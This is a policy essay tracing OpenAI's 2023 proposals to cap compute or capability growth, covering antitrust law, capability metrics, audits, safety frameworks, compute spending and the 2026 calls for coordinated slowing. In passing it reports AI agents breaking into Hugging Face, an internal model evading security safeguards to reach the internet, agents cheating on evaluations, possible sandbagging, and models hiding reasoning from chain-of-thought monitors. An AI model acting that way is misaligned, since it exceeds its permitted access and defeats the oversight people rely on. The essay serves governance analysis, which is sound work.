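Equal compute would not produce equally capable models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability. At one doubling a year, a 61-fold difference equals almost six years of permitted growth. A company with unusually good private methods could therefore stay well ahead under a common compute limit.

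### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree on a growth limit are agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which competition law often forbids. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically mentions agreements that limit or control "technical development".

Companies have faced legal trouble before over agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial. AI developers could answer that their case is different because they wanted to delay a dangerous technology, while pollution controls reduce harm.

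That answer might not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because US antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. A common growth factor would be especially hard to defend, since it would protect the leader's position as well as the public.

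Verification adds to the problem because developers checking one another would have to reveal the size and timing of future training runs, and rivals could use that information to coordinate prices and product launches. An independent inspector could collect the figures and report only whether each company had complied.

A limit that governments impose by law largely avoids the antitrust problem, and American companies are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law. The May proposal is therefore somewhat safer legally than the February one, provided governments give the new organization legal authority. OpenAI did not mention competition law in either text, though the issue came up again in 2026 with a request for an antitrust waiver.

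### Choosing a unit of capability

The May proposal would need the parties to express capability as a number, but in 2023 they had no agreed unit. Developers reported scores on separate tests, and the size of an improvement varied widely between them. By OpenAI's figures, scores rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 by 6% on the reading and writing part of the SAT, 23% on a broad academic test called MMLU and 39% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but fell by 17% on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for schoolchildren. A limit of 30% growth would have prohibited GPT-4 if capability were measured by HumanEval, and permitted it under any of the other three tests.

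Percentage scores also have a maximum. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so no later model could score more than 16% higher, however capable it was.

Two better candidates appeared in 2025. One is the time horizon, from METR (formerly ARC Evals). METR pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the time people need increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. METR (2026) found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so negotiators could, for example, allow one doubling a year.

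The measure has practical problems as a legal standard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks and that METR does not cover every notable model. Reviewers also have to look for cases where the agent cheated. Since May 2026, METR has warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A limit would need new, longer tasks ready before each generation of models, and people would first have to spend days or weeks completing them.

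The other candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It places models and benchmarks on one scale and assumes that a model's expected result depends on how far its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

expected result = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the slope shows how sharply a benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model should score 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of one, it should score 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if its ability is two units above. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests.

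Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which gives GPT-4 a score of 126. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the highest score in September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's 166. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

The choice between these units would decide how strict the limit was. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Suppose a model scores 150 on the index and the limit allows growth of 10% a year. Applied to the index, the limit would permit a gain of 15 points, which is slightly more than the recent trend, so it would restrict nothing. Applied to the time horizon, it would permit progress worth less than one index point, about a twentieth of the trend. A sensible agreement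 would specify points, since Epoch AI chose the index's scale for convenience and percentages of a score therefore make little sense.

A capability limit can also prohibit models that a compute limit would allow. If developers had agreed in March 2023 to raise the best score by no more than seven points a year, the first leading model in Epoch AI's data to break the limit would have been OpenAI's o1, which scored 143 in December 2024, when the limit was 138.5. The following April, o3 scored 147, above the limit of 141, even though its training compute was well within the illustrative cap of one doubling a year.

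Measurement error would make such a rule hard to enforce. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, wider than the seven points allowed per year. Inspectors would often be unable to tell whether a developer had broken the limit, and each close case could hold up a product worth billions of dollars. Developers, who now compete for high scores, could also gain under a limit by hiding their models' abilities during testing.

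### Predicting capability before training

Developers can measure a model's capability only once it exists, so a workable limit would depend on forecasts. GPT-4's technical report was the best public evidence in 2023 that such forecasts were possible. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, which relates loss to training compute, to much smaller models. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI tested the forecast on internal code that was not in the training data.

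To forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded a forecast for each group before training ended. The published example, the forecast for the third-easiest group, was very accurate, and the other forecasts were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI expected.

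Forecasting capabilities from small models is impressive, but it only works for problems that those models solve at least occasionally, because nobody can estimate a trend when every score is zero. An agreement on dangerous capabilities would be most concerned with things that no earlier model could do, which are harder to forecast. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs. If all the leading developers had done so, they would have learned how far a limit could rely on forecasts.

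Forecasts can also become outdated after training, because developers improve finished models with further reinforcement learning, better tools and more time to reason. An agreement would have to specify when inspectors measure a model and whether its developer must apply for permission again after each improvement. It would also need a rule for accidental violations. The developer might have to withhold the model until the permitted level rose to match it, or deduct the excess from the next year's allowance.

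### Should OpenAI have named numbers in 2023?

OpenAI had good reasons to leave some numbers open. Neither the time horizon nor the capability index existed in 2023. Any limit on the growth rate of compute would have depended on uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress, and a cap on final training runs would have missed much of the shift to reasoning models. A precise public offer to competitors might also have attracted antitrust attention.

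OpenAI proposed no process for agreeing on figures for its growth limits. International agreements often start with a principle and add figures later. The 1992 UN climate convention, for example, set no binding emissions targets for individual countries, but it committed governments to report their emissions and keep meeting, which gave them a process for agreeing on targets. The Kyoto Protocol added binding targets five years later.

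The opposing charge is that OpenAI could never break the limit it suggested, because the limit did not specify a rate. This is correct, since any growth in its models since 2023, however fast, is consistent with "a certain rate per year". The omission does not show that OpenAI was insincere, because it had suggested an agreement and had not promised to restrain itself alone, but it does mean that the suggestion deserves little credit as a safeguard.

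The defense works for the rate and the unit of capability. It works much less well for the trigger and the parties, because OpenAI could have discussed those without new measurements. For example, it could have named a date by which it would discuss the growth limit with Anthropic and DeepMind, and anyone could then have checked whether it had.

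## What became of audits, reviews and compute restraint

By December 2026, independent audits had advanced further than anything else Altman suggested in his February 2023 essay. The limit on compute growth had made no progress, and OpenAI had arranged to buy far more computing power than it had when he wrote the essay.

### Audits before release

Altman had promised more detail on audits "later this year", and OpenAI provided some. In July 2023 it joined six other companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of models before release. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so GPT-4 was exempt. On 18 December, OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling catastrophic risks. Independent third parties would audit OpenAI's risk evaluations, either by repeating them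 or by checking the methods. OpenAI's leadership, its board and a new internal Safety Advisory Group would decide when audits took place.

None of this allowed an auditor to delay a release, a power OpenAI kept for itself. In a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said its Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

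The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was less firm about outside evaluation. OpenAI would work with third-party evaluators if it thought a model warranted deeper testing and this was feasible. The advisory group would make recommendations, which leadership could reject.

Outsiders have mostly tested OpenAI's models rather than audited the company, which would mean checking its claims against the evidence for them. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model could work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Such tests can catch a dangerous ability that OpenAI has missed, but they reveal little about how the company trains its models or monitors them internally.

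In September 2026, two months after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI offered to let outside groups assess its models at an earlier stage. 杨 reported in *OpenAI新举措*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that such groups had usually assessed models only before release and would now also assess training and internal evaluations. OpenAI was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, which had already investigated the break-in at its request. It might also invite assessors into its offices for the most sensitive work. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had not confirmed any partner or set terms of access.

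OpenAI published the terms on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI also published protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings.

Critics compared this with Altman's promise in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation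 becomes substantive.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Even so, the rule about conversations is a serious weakness, because an employee worried about safety has good reason to keep quiet if management will hear about it first. The program still improves on earlier testing, since assessors can now see some of the training process as well as the resulting model.

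### Audits in law

Illinois has gone further than OpenAI did voluntarily. Its law SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Altman, however, suggested an audit before release. Under the annual requirement, a developer that releases a new model every few months could release several between audits.

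OpenAI supported the Illinois law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, then announced the company's support for four California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision. Two concern auditors. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and follow rules on independence and transparency. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had led it to reconsider.

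OpenAI would prefer federal rules and summarized its plan for them in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the full blueprint provision by provision and found that the proposed audits depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. It also worried that if Congress overrode state AI laws before the federal system was ready, neither would be in operation.

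Under OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, a federal agency would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. In 2023 Altman had left open whether an auditor could stop a release. Eight days after OpenAI published the blueprint, Anthropic published a rival plan that would let the government block or reverse a release.

### Public standards

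Altman had also wanted public standards for stopping a training run, releasing a model and withdrawing one. OpenAI wrote its own standards in the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

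Under the 2023 trial version, OpenAI was also to repeat its safety evaluations whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled. This would not in itself have slowed growth, but a model could not have grown very far without a new check.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall risk does not rise. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The exception is understandable for a company acting alone, since strict rules at one developer do little good if customers move to a less careful one, but it also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

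In August 2026, the framework contributed to OpenAI's decision to delay a training run. The company had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behavior and the company's safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. However, OpenAI had written the framework itself and decided for itself how to apply it.

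### Review before training

There appears to be no public case of an outside body reviewing one of OpenAI's frontier training runs before it began, but OpenAI has introduced internal review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working toward full safety cases.

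卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, also for Wallstreetcn, described how the process is supposed to work:

- The training team explains how it will keep the model from learning bad behavior, contain it in an isolated computing environment and monitor it.
- Someone else writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond.
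- A head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.

As written, this process is demanding, especially because it gives individuals a veto. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify the case, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and is responsible for its commercial success as well as its safety. An outside reviewer with the same veto would not have that commercial responsibility.

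The process also covers a different stage of training from the one Altman described. He wrote about review "before starting to train future systems", which in early 2023 would mainly have meant pretraining. The process covers reinforcement learning, which starts from an existing model, so reviewers can test that model instead of relying on forecasts. That makes the review more reliable, but by then OpenAI has already decided to build the underlying model.

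OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These reviews could keep a dangerous model away from staff or customers, but they come after at least some of the training.

### What governments learn about large training runs

An October 2023 order by President Biden required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report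 serious incidents.

The European rule is the closest to what Altman suggested, because a developer that plans a large run usually knows in advance how much compute it will use. Its threshold is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, while the American threshold is nearly five times that estimate. California's law gives the public and the state more information about safety practices but does not require advance notice of each run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document, applies the company's risk assessments under both laws to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

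### OpenAI's growing supply of compute

Altman's remaining suggestion was that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. In the years that followed, he announced or sought the following:

| Date | Plan | Size |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Reported talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to expand chip production | Up to $7 trillion |
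| January 2025 | Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and others to build US data centers | $500 billion over four years |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's total compute commitments | About 30 gigawatts, costing about $1.4 trillion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's infrastructure spending target through 2030 | $600 billion |

The 2025 commitments included deals with the cloud providers Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Altman hoped to go further and eventually add a gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, every week. In a September 2025 blog post about this goal, he called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue".

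Futurism's *Bragging Rights* put the newest target, $600 billion, at less than half of what OpenAI had originally promised, but the two figures cover different periods. Altman had described the original $1.4 trillion as commitments over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. If the $600 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $120 billion a year, about a third less.

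OpenAI's actual capacity also grew, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026. That is roughly a tripling each year; doubling each year would have brought it to 0.8 gigawatts. The number of calculations grew even faster because newer chips do more per watt.

These numbers do not measure the growth rate of compute for new models, which Altman had suggested limiting. Much of OpenAI's capacity serves customers, and GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI would probably have broken a limit of one doubling a year on its total compute, but a similar limit on each model's pretraining compute might sometimes have had no effect.

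### Garrison Lovely's argument about the chip plan

The reported $7 trillion plan drew the most direct comparison with the February essay. The journalist Garrison Lovely made it the next day in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum and in his newsletter, Obsolete.

Lovely started from Altman's claim that an early AGI would leave less of a compute overhang. If the first human-level AI needs almost as much compute as anyone can assemble, its developers cannot make it much larger until someone builds more chips, so chip production limits the speed of takeoff. More chip factories would loosen that limit and bring AGI closer, leaving safety researchers less time both before and during takeoff. Altman had also argued that working with stronger models helps safety research. Lovely replied that cheaper compute speeds up AI without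 necessarily improving anyone's understanding of it.

Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but calculated that even 1% of that sum would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. He gave OpenAI credit for publishing its reasoning, and said he would like to hear from Altman if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs.

One forum reader collected similar reactions from Alexander and Mowshowitz. Alexander thought OpenAI cared about safety, but only as long as this did not slow its efforts to build bigger AI systems. Mowshowitz wrote that a company cannot try to multiply investment in hardware and also say it must hurry because of an overhang, adding, "Or, well, you can, but we won’t believe you."

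One of Altman's defenders on the forum suggested that he might believe faster AI is good. Someone who gives a lot of weight to people alive today could accept some extra risk for earlier medical and economic benefits. Another reader doubted that most people would accept, for example, a 7% chance of extinction to reach immortality slightly sooner. The defender answered that people weigh a technology's benefits against its risks, and that OpenAI seemed to care about both speed and safety. This may explain why Altman wanted more chips, but it does not reconcile the plan with his worry about an overhang.

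Another reader thought Altman might believe that a bigger lead would give OpenAI more control at important moments, and that chips unavailable to its rivals would protect that lead. But the reported plan was to expand the general supply of chips. A critic replied that spreading many new factories around the world would reduce centralization and make specialized chips harder to contain.

A better defense is that chips create an overhang only if nobody is using them for AI. If every new chip goes straight into an AI data center, developers can learn from each increase in scale, and no idle stock builds up. On this view, an early and steady expansion is safer than years of delay followed by a rush.

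This answers only part of Lovely's argument. Suppose developers always use every available chip for training, and AGI takes 10²⁷ FLOP. They then build AGI as soon as they can assemble that much compute, so there is no overhang at that moment, however fast the supply has been growing. But the growth rate still matters afterward. A year later, the largest run can use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the supply doubles each year, or 5 × 10²⁷ if it grows fivefold. More chip factories can therefore speed up takeoff even with no idle chips.

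Denain and Wu found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. The company could have done a much larger run by stopping its experiments, as long as it could connect enough chips, and could have added compute by diverting chips that were serving customers. A large commercial supply of compute could therefore be an overhang even when it is all in use.

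### How OpenAI could defend its record

OpenAI did not break a promise by buying chips. It can argue that 2024 and 2025 were too early for a limit, and nobody can show otherwise because no trigger for the limit was stated. That argument became harder to make in 2026, when OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and called for what Lehane described as "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping development.

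OpenAI can also say that it proposed an agreement among several developers, not restraint by OpenAI alone. This is its best defense, but large compute contracts make such an agreement more expensive to accept. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, uses 40 to create new models and 60 to serve customers, and has committed to buying 300 units next year. With the same split, it would use 120 units for new models, but a limit of one doubling would allow only 80. It would still have to pay for the other 40.

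The limit costs the developer little if customers want that extra capacity. Otherwise, the developer has paid for chips it cannot fully use, and those chips add to the overhang. The contracts do not prevent OpenAI from joining an agreement, but they give it a financial reason to prefer a loose one.

The defense would also be stronger if OpenAI had visibly tried to arrange an agreement. In July 2023 it founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Several of the companies that would have had to accept a limit could meet there regularly, but the forum's public work has covered safety research and shared practices, not how fast its members should scale up.

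## OpenAI's renewed call for coordinated slowing in 2026

OpenAI raised coordinated slowing again in November 2025 and argued for it more strongly through 2026. By December the heads of its main rivals were saying much the same. OpenAI now wanted developers to slow down whenever they could not show that continuing was safe, and it did not revive its 2023 suggestion of limits on how fast compute or capability may grow.

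### The subject returns, November 2025 to July 2026

In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI treated slowing as an open question, writing that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI approaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. OpenAI also wanted frontier developers to agree on safety principles and on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". A growth limit would be one such mechanism, but the only example OpenAI gave was a common standard for testing whether developers can keep control of their AI systems.

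As in May 2023, OpenAI wanted to leave existing systems mostly alone, writing that AI "at around today's capability levels" should spread everywhere with little additional regulation. The exempt level had risen a long way, from GPT-4 in 2023 to systems that by late 2025 could, by OpenAI's account, beat the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. OpenAI may have been right both times that its current models were safe enough, but a threshold never restricts anyone if it keeps rising to exempt the newest models.

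In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" an international body should eventually coordinate the leading AI efforts, and that one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". OpenAI had indeed proposed a body like the IAEA in May 2023, but that body would have enforced a yearly limit. Altman and Pachocki proposed no such limit, and did not say who would decide when slowing was needed or how much slowing would follow.

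They also predicted that AI systems doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. OpenAI's first goal was to build such a system, because they thought alignment research would need its help. They expected that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. OpenAI was therefore working to speed up the process it wanted the world to be able to slow. The plan makes sense if the international body is ready in time, but they gave no date for it.

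In July, employees of the frontier companies used *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By the end of the month, 1,171 of them had signed it, including Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Jack Clark, who had reviewed Altman's February 2023 draft.

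The signatories wanted the option to slow down, and wrote that the world currently lacks the tools to do so. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their position is more modest than either of OpenAI's 2023 proposals and more practical, because a limit is of little use until developers can check that their rivals are keeping to it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

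### Safety bars instead of a yearly rate

OpenAI's case became more urgent on 6 September, when Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". A safety bar is a standard a developer must meet before it may continue. Pachocki wanted governments to turn companies' own rules, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, into widely mandated bars. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

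Pachocki's main worry was monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI tries not to train models on how this reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. He reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

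Three days later, Lehane wrote that if developers cannot meet certain safety bars without slowing the growth of capability, they should prioritize meeting the bars. He also wanted compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and said OpenAI would work on voluntary standards with other developers whether or not the government helped.

Unlike the growth limits of 2023, a safety bar rewards safety work. Under a limit of one doubling a year, a developer with excellent safeguards has to wait as long as a careless one. A safety bar lets the careful developer increase its compute tenfold as soon as it passes, while the careless one can't add any. Negotiators also don't have to choose a growth rate.

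A bar that tests only whether a model is safe addresses just one of the two reasons Altman gave for slowing in February 2023, because it doesn't give society time to adapt. If AI systems speed up safety research as much as OpenAI hopes, developers might pass one bar after another within a few months, and people would have no more time to adjust than without any bars.

Pachocki also gave a good argument for a compute limit, though he did not propose one. He thought new algorithms were largely discovered while scaling up, and wrote that algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute". If he is right, a compute limit would also slow algorithmic progress, as the model by Whitfill and colleagues predicts.

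He also saw the need to defend against other people's AI as the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, for instance to secure computer systems before attackers get equally good tools. He would not accept this as an excuse for recklessness, but it makes any fixed yearly limit harder to justify, because the right pace depends on what the attackers have.

### The September agreement

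On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slowing the improvement of AI models. Two developments had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

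He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

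The phrase about the rate of progress is closer to OpenAI's May 2023 proposal than anything OpenAI itself wrote in 2026, but the word "unchecked" makes it less strict than that proposal. Amodei explained pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. On that reading, progress could continue as fast as the evaluators' checks allow.

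Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In practice this meant an antitrust waiver.

He thought slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He wrote that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believed that even an extra year or two of alignment research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

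Specialists disagreed about this. Soares and the researchers Alexander consulted said in 2023 that existing models would keep them busy for a long time. Amodei also considers only one use of the time. Negotiating an agreement and building the means to verify it take years too, and developers could have started both in 2023 without a more capable model to study.

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's 2023 proposals had needed this kind of support from rivals but had not visibly received it. The leaders had endorsed a direction but still had to settle nearly all the terms that OpenAI left open in 2023.

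Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Such standards could include a growth limit, but he did not specifically request one.

On 29 September the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described it as a promise to "self-police". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Neither account mentions a growth rate or compute limit in the Accord. It may still help, because outside evaluators would make a later limit easier to enforce, but two months after the signing Amodei was asking Congress for speed limits.

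### Where the compute went when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI slowed some of its own work three times in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, it confined Astra to higher-security environments because of early evidence about the model's cyber capabilities.

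OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet. It signed the Accord during this pause. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

In the week after the August restriction, the computing power OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

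The other models must have started with almost three times as much compute as Astra, because a 17.2% rise in their compute offset 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra's. If the total before the restriction was 100 units, the approximate figures are as follows.

| | Before | The following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +17.2% |
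| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3% |

A large cut in one kind of work therefore reduced total compute use by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" and that researchers will find other uses for it when new rules restrict one use. The Next Web was more critical, treating the figures as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work.

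The restriction did what OpenAI intended, since much less Astra work went on while the safeguards were being improved, but it did not reduce total AI development much. It is harder to tell whether it slowed progress. Training and experiments on weaker models are presumably less useful for advancing the frontier, or OpenAI would have been doing more of them already. But researchers can try out methods on those models and apply them to Astra once the restriction ends.

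The figures cover one week at one company, and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed. Astra's allocation had also been unusual before the August cut, because most of it went to testing the new security measures between 20 July and 6 August. The cut therefore partly reduced safety testing.

Even so, the episode suggests a risk in limiting only one kind of compute. If an agreement restricted only each developer's largest training run, developers could use the compute saved for smaller models, experiments or further training of existing models. Altman's broader February 2023 wording would cover most of those uses, but an inspector would have to see how a company divides its chips among them.

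A developer could also move the chips to something harmless. The think tank IFP based its definition of pacing on this possibility. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, governments would encourage companies to move compute and staff from the risky activities to serving customers and building applications, or to research that makes automated AI research safer. Under this approach, moving compute to another use is a problem only if that use is also dangerous.

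### Ceilings and waiting periods in November

In October, a new kind of slowdown was widely discussed at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) described an emerging push to consider limits on how smart a model can be.

OpenAI adopted a version of this on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

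Of OpenAI's 2026 statements, the November one is closest to the May 2023 proposal, since both would limit capability itself. The 2023 limit would have risen by a set amount each year, while the 2026 limit would rise when safeguards justified it, whether that took three months or ten years. The 2026 limit could be much stricter than a yearly rate, or no restriction at all, depending on how hard the thresholds are to pass.

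OpenAI now also had a candidate for the unit of measurement, which it had lacked in 2023. The week before, Pachocki had proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own results. OpenAI called it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity follows directly from the loss that developers already track in training:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, doubling the compute would reduce that loss to about 1.93 and the perplexity to about 6.9.

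A big advantage of perplexity as a legal standard is that developers would rarely cross a limit by accident, because they can forecast loss accurately before training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Perplexity also fits Pachocki's concern about monitoring, because it mainly measures pretraining, and he had observed that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they do not write out their reasoning. OpenAI said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

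Reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning can make a model far more capable, or more dangerous, without improving its perplexity score, which measures how well it predicts ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity could therefore miss these changes. The score also compares a model with a body of text rather than a person, so OpenAI would need some further step to turn it into a limit "relative to people".

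Constantin pointed out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Its 2023 proposals also lacked a starting level and specific penalties. Downes (2026), in a comment on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because the proposal names a measure that other developers can accept or reject. But no developer has to change its plans until someone picks a threshold.

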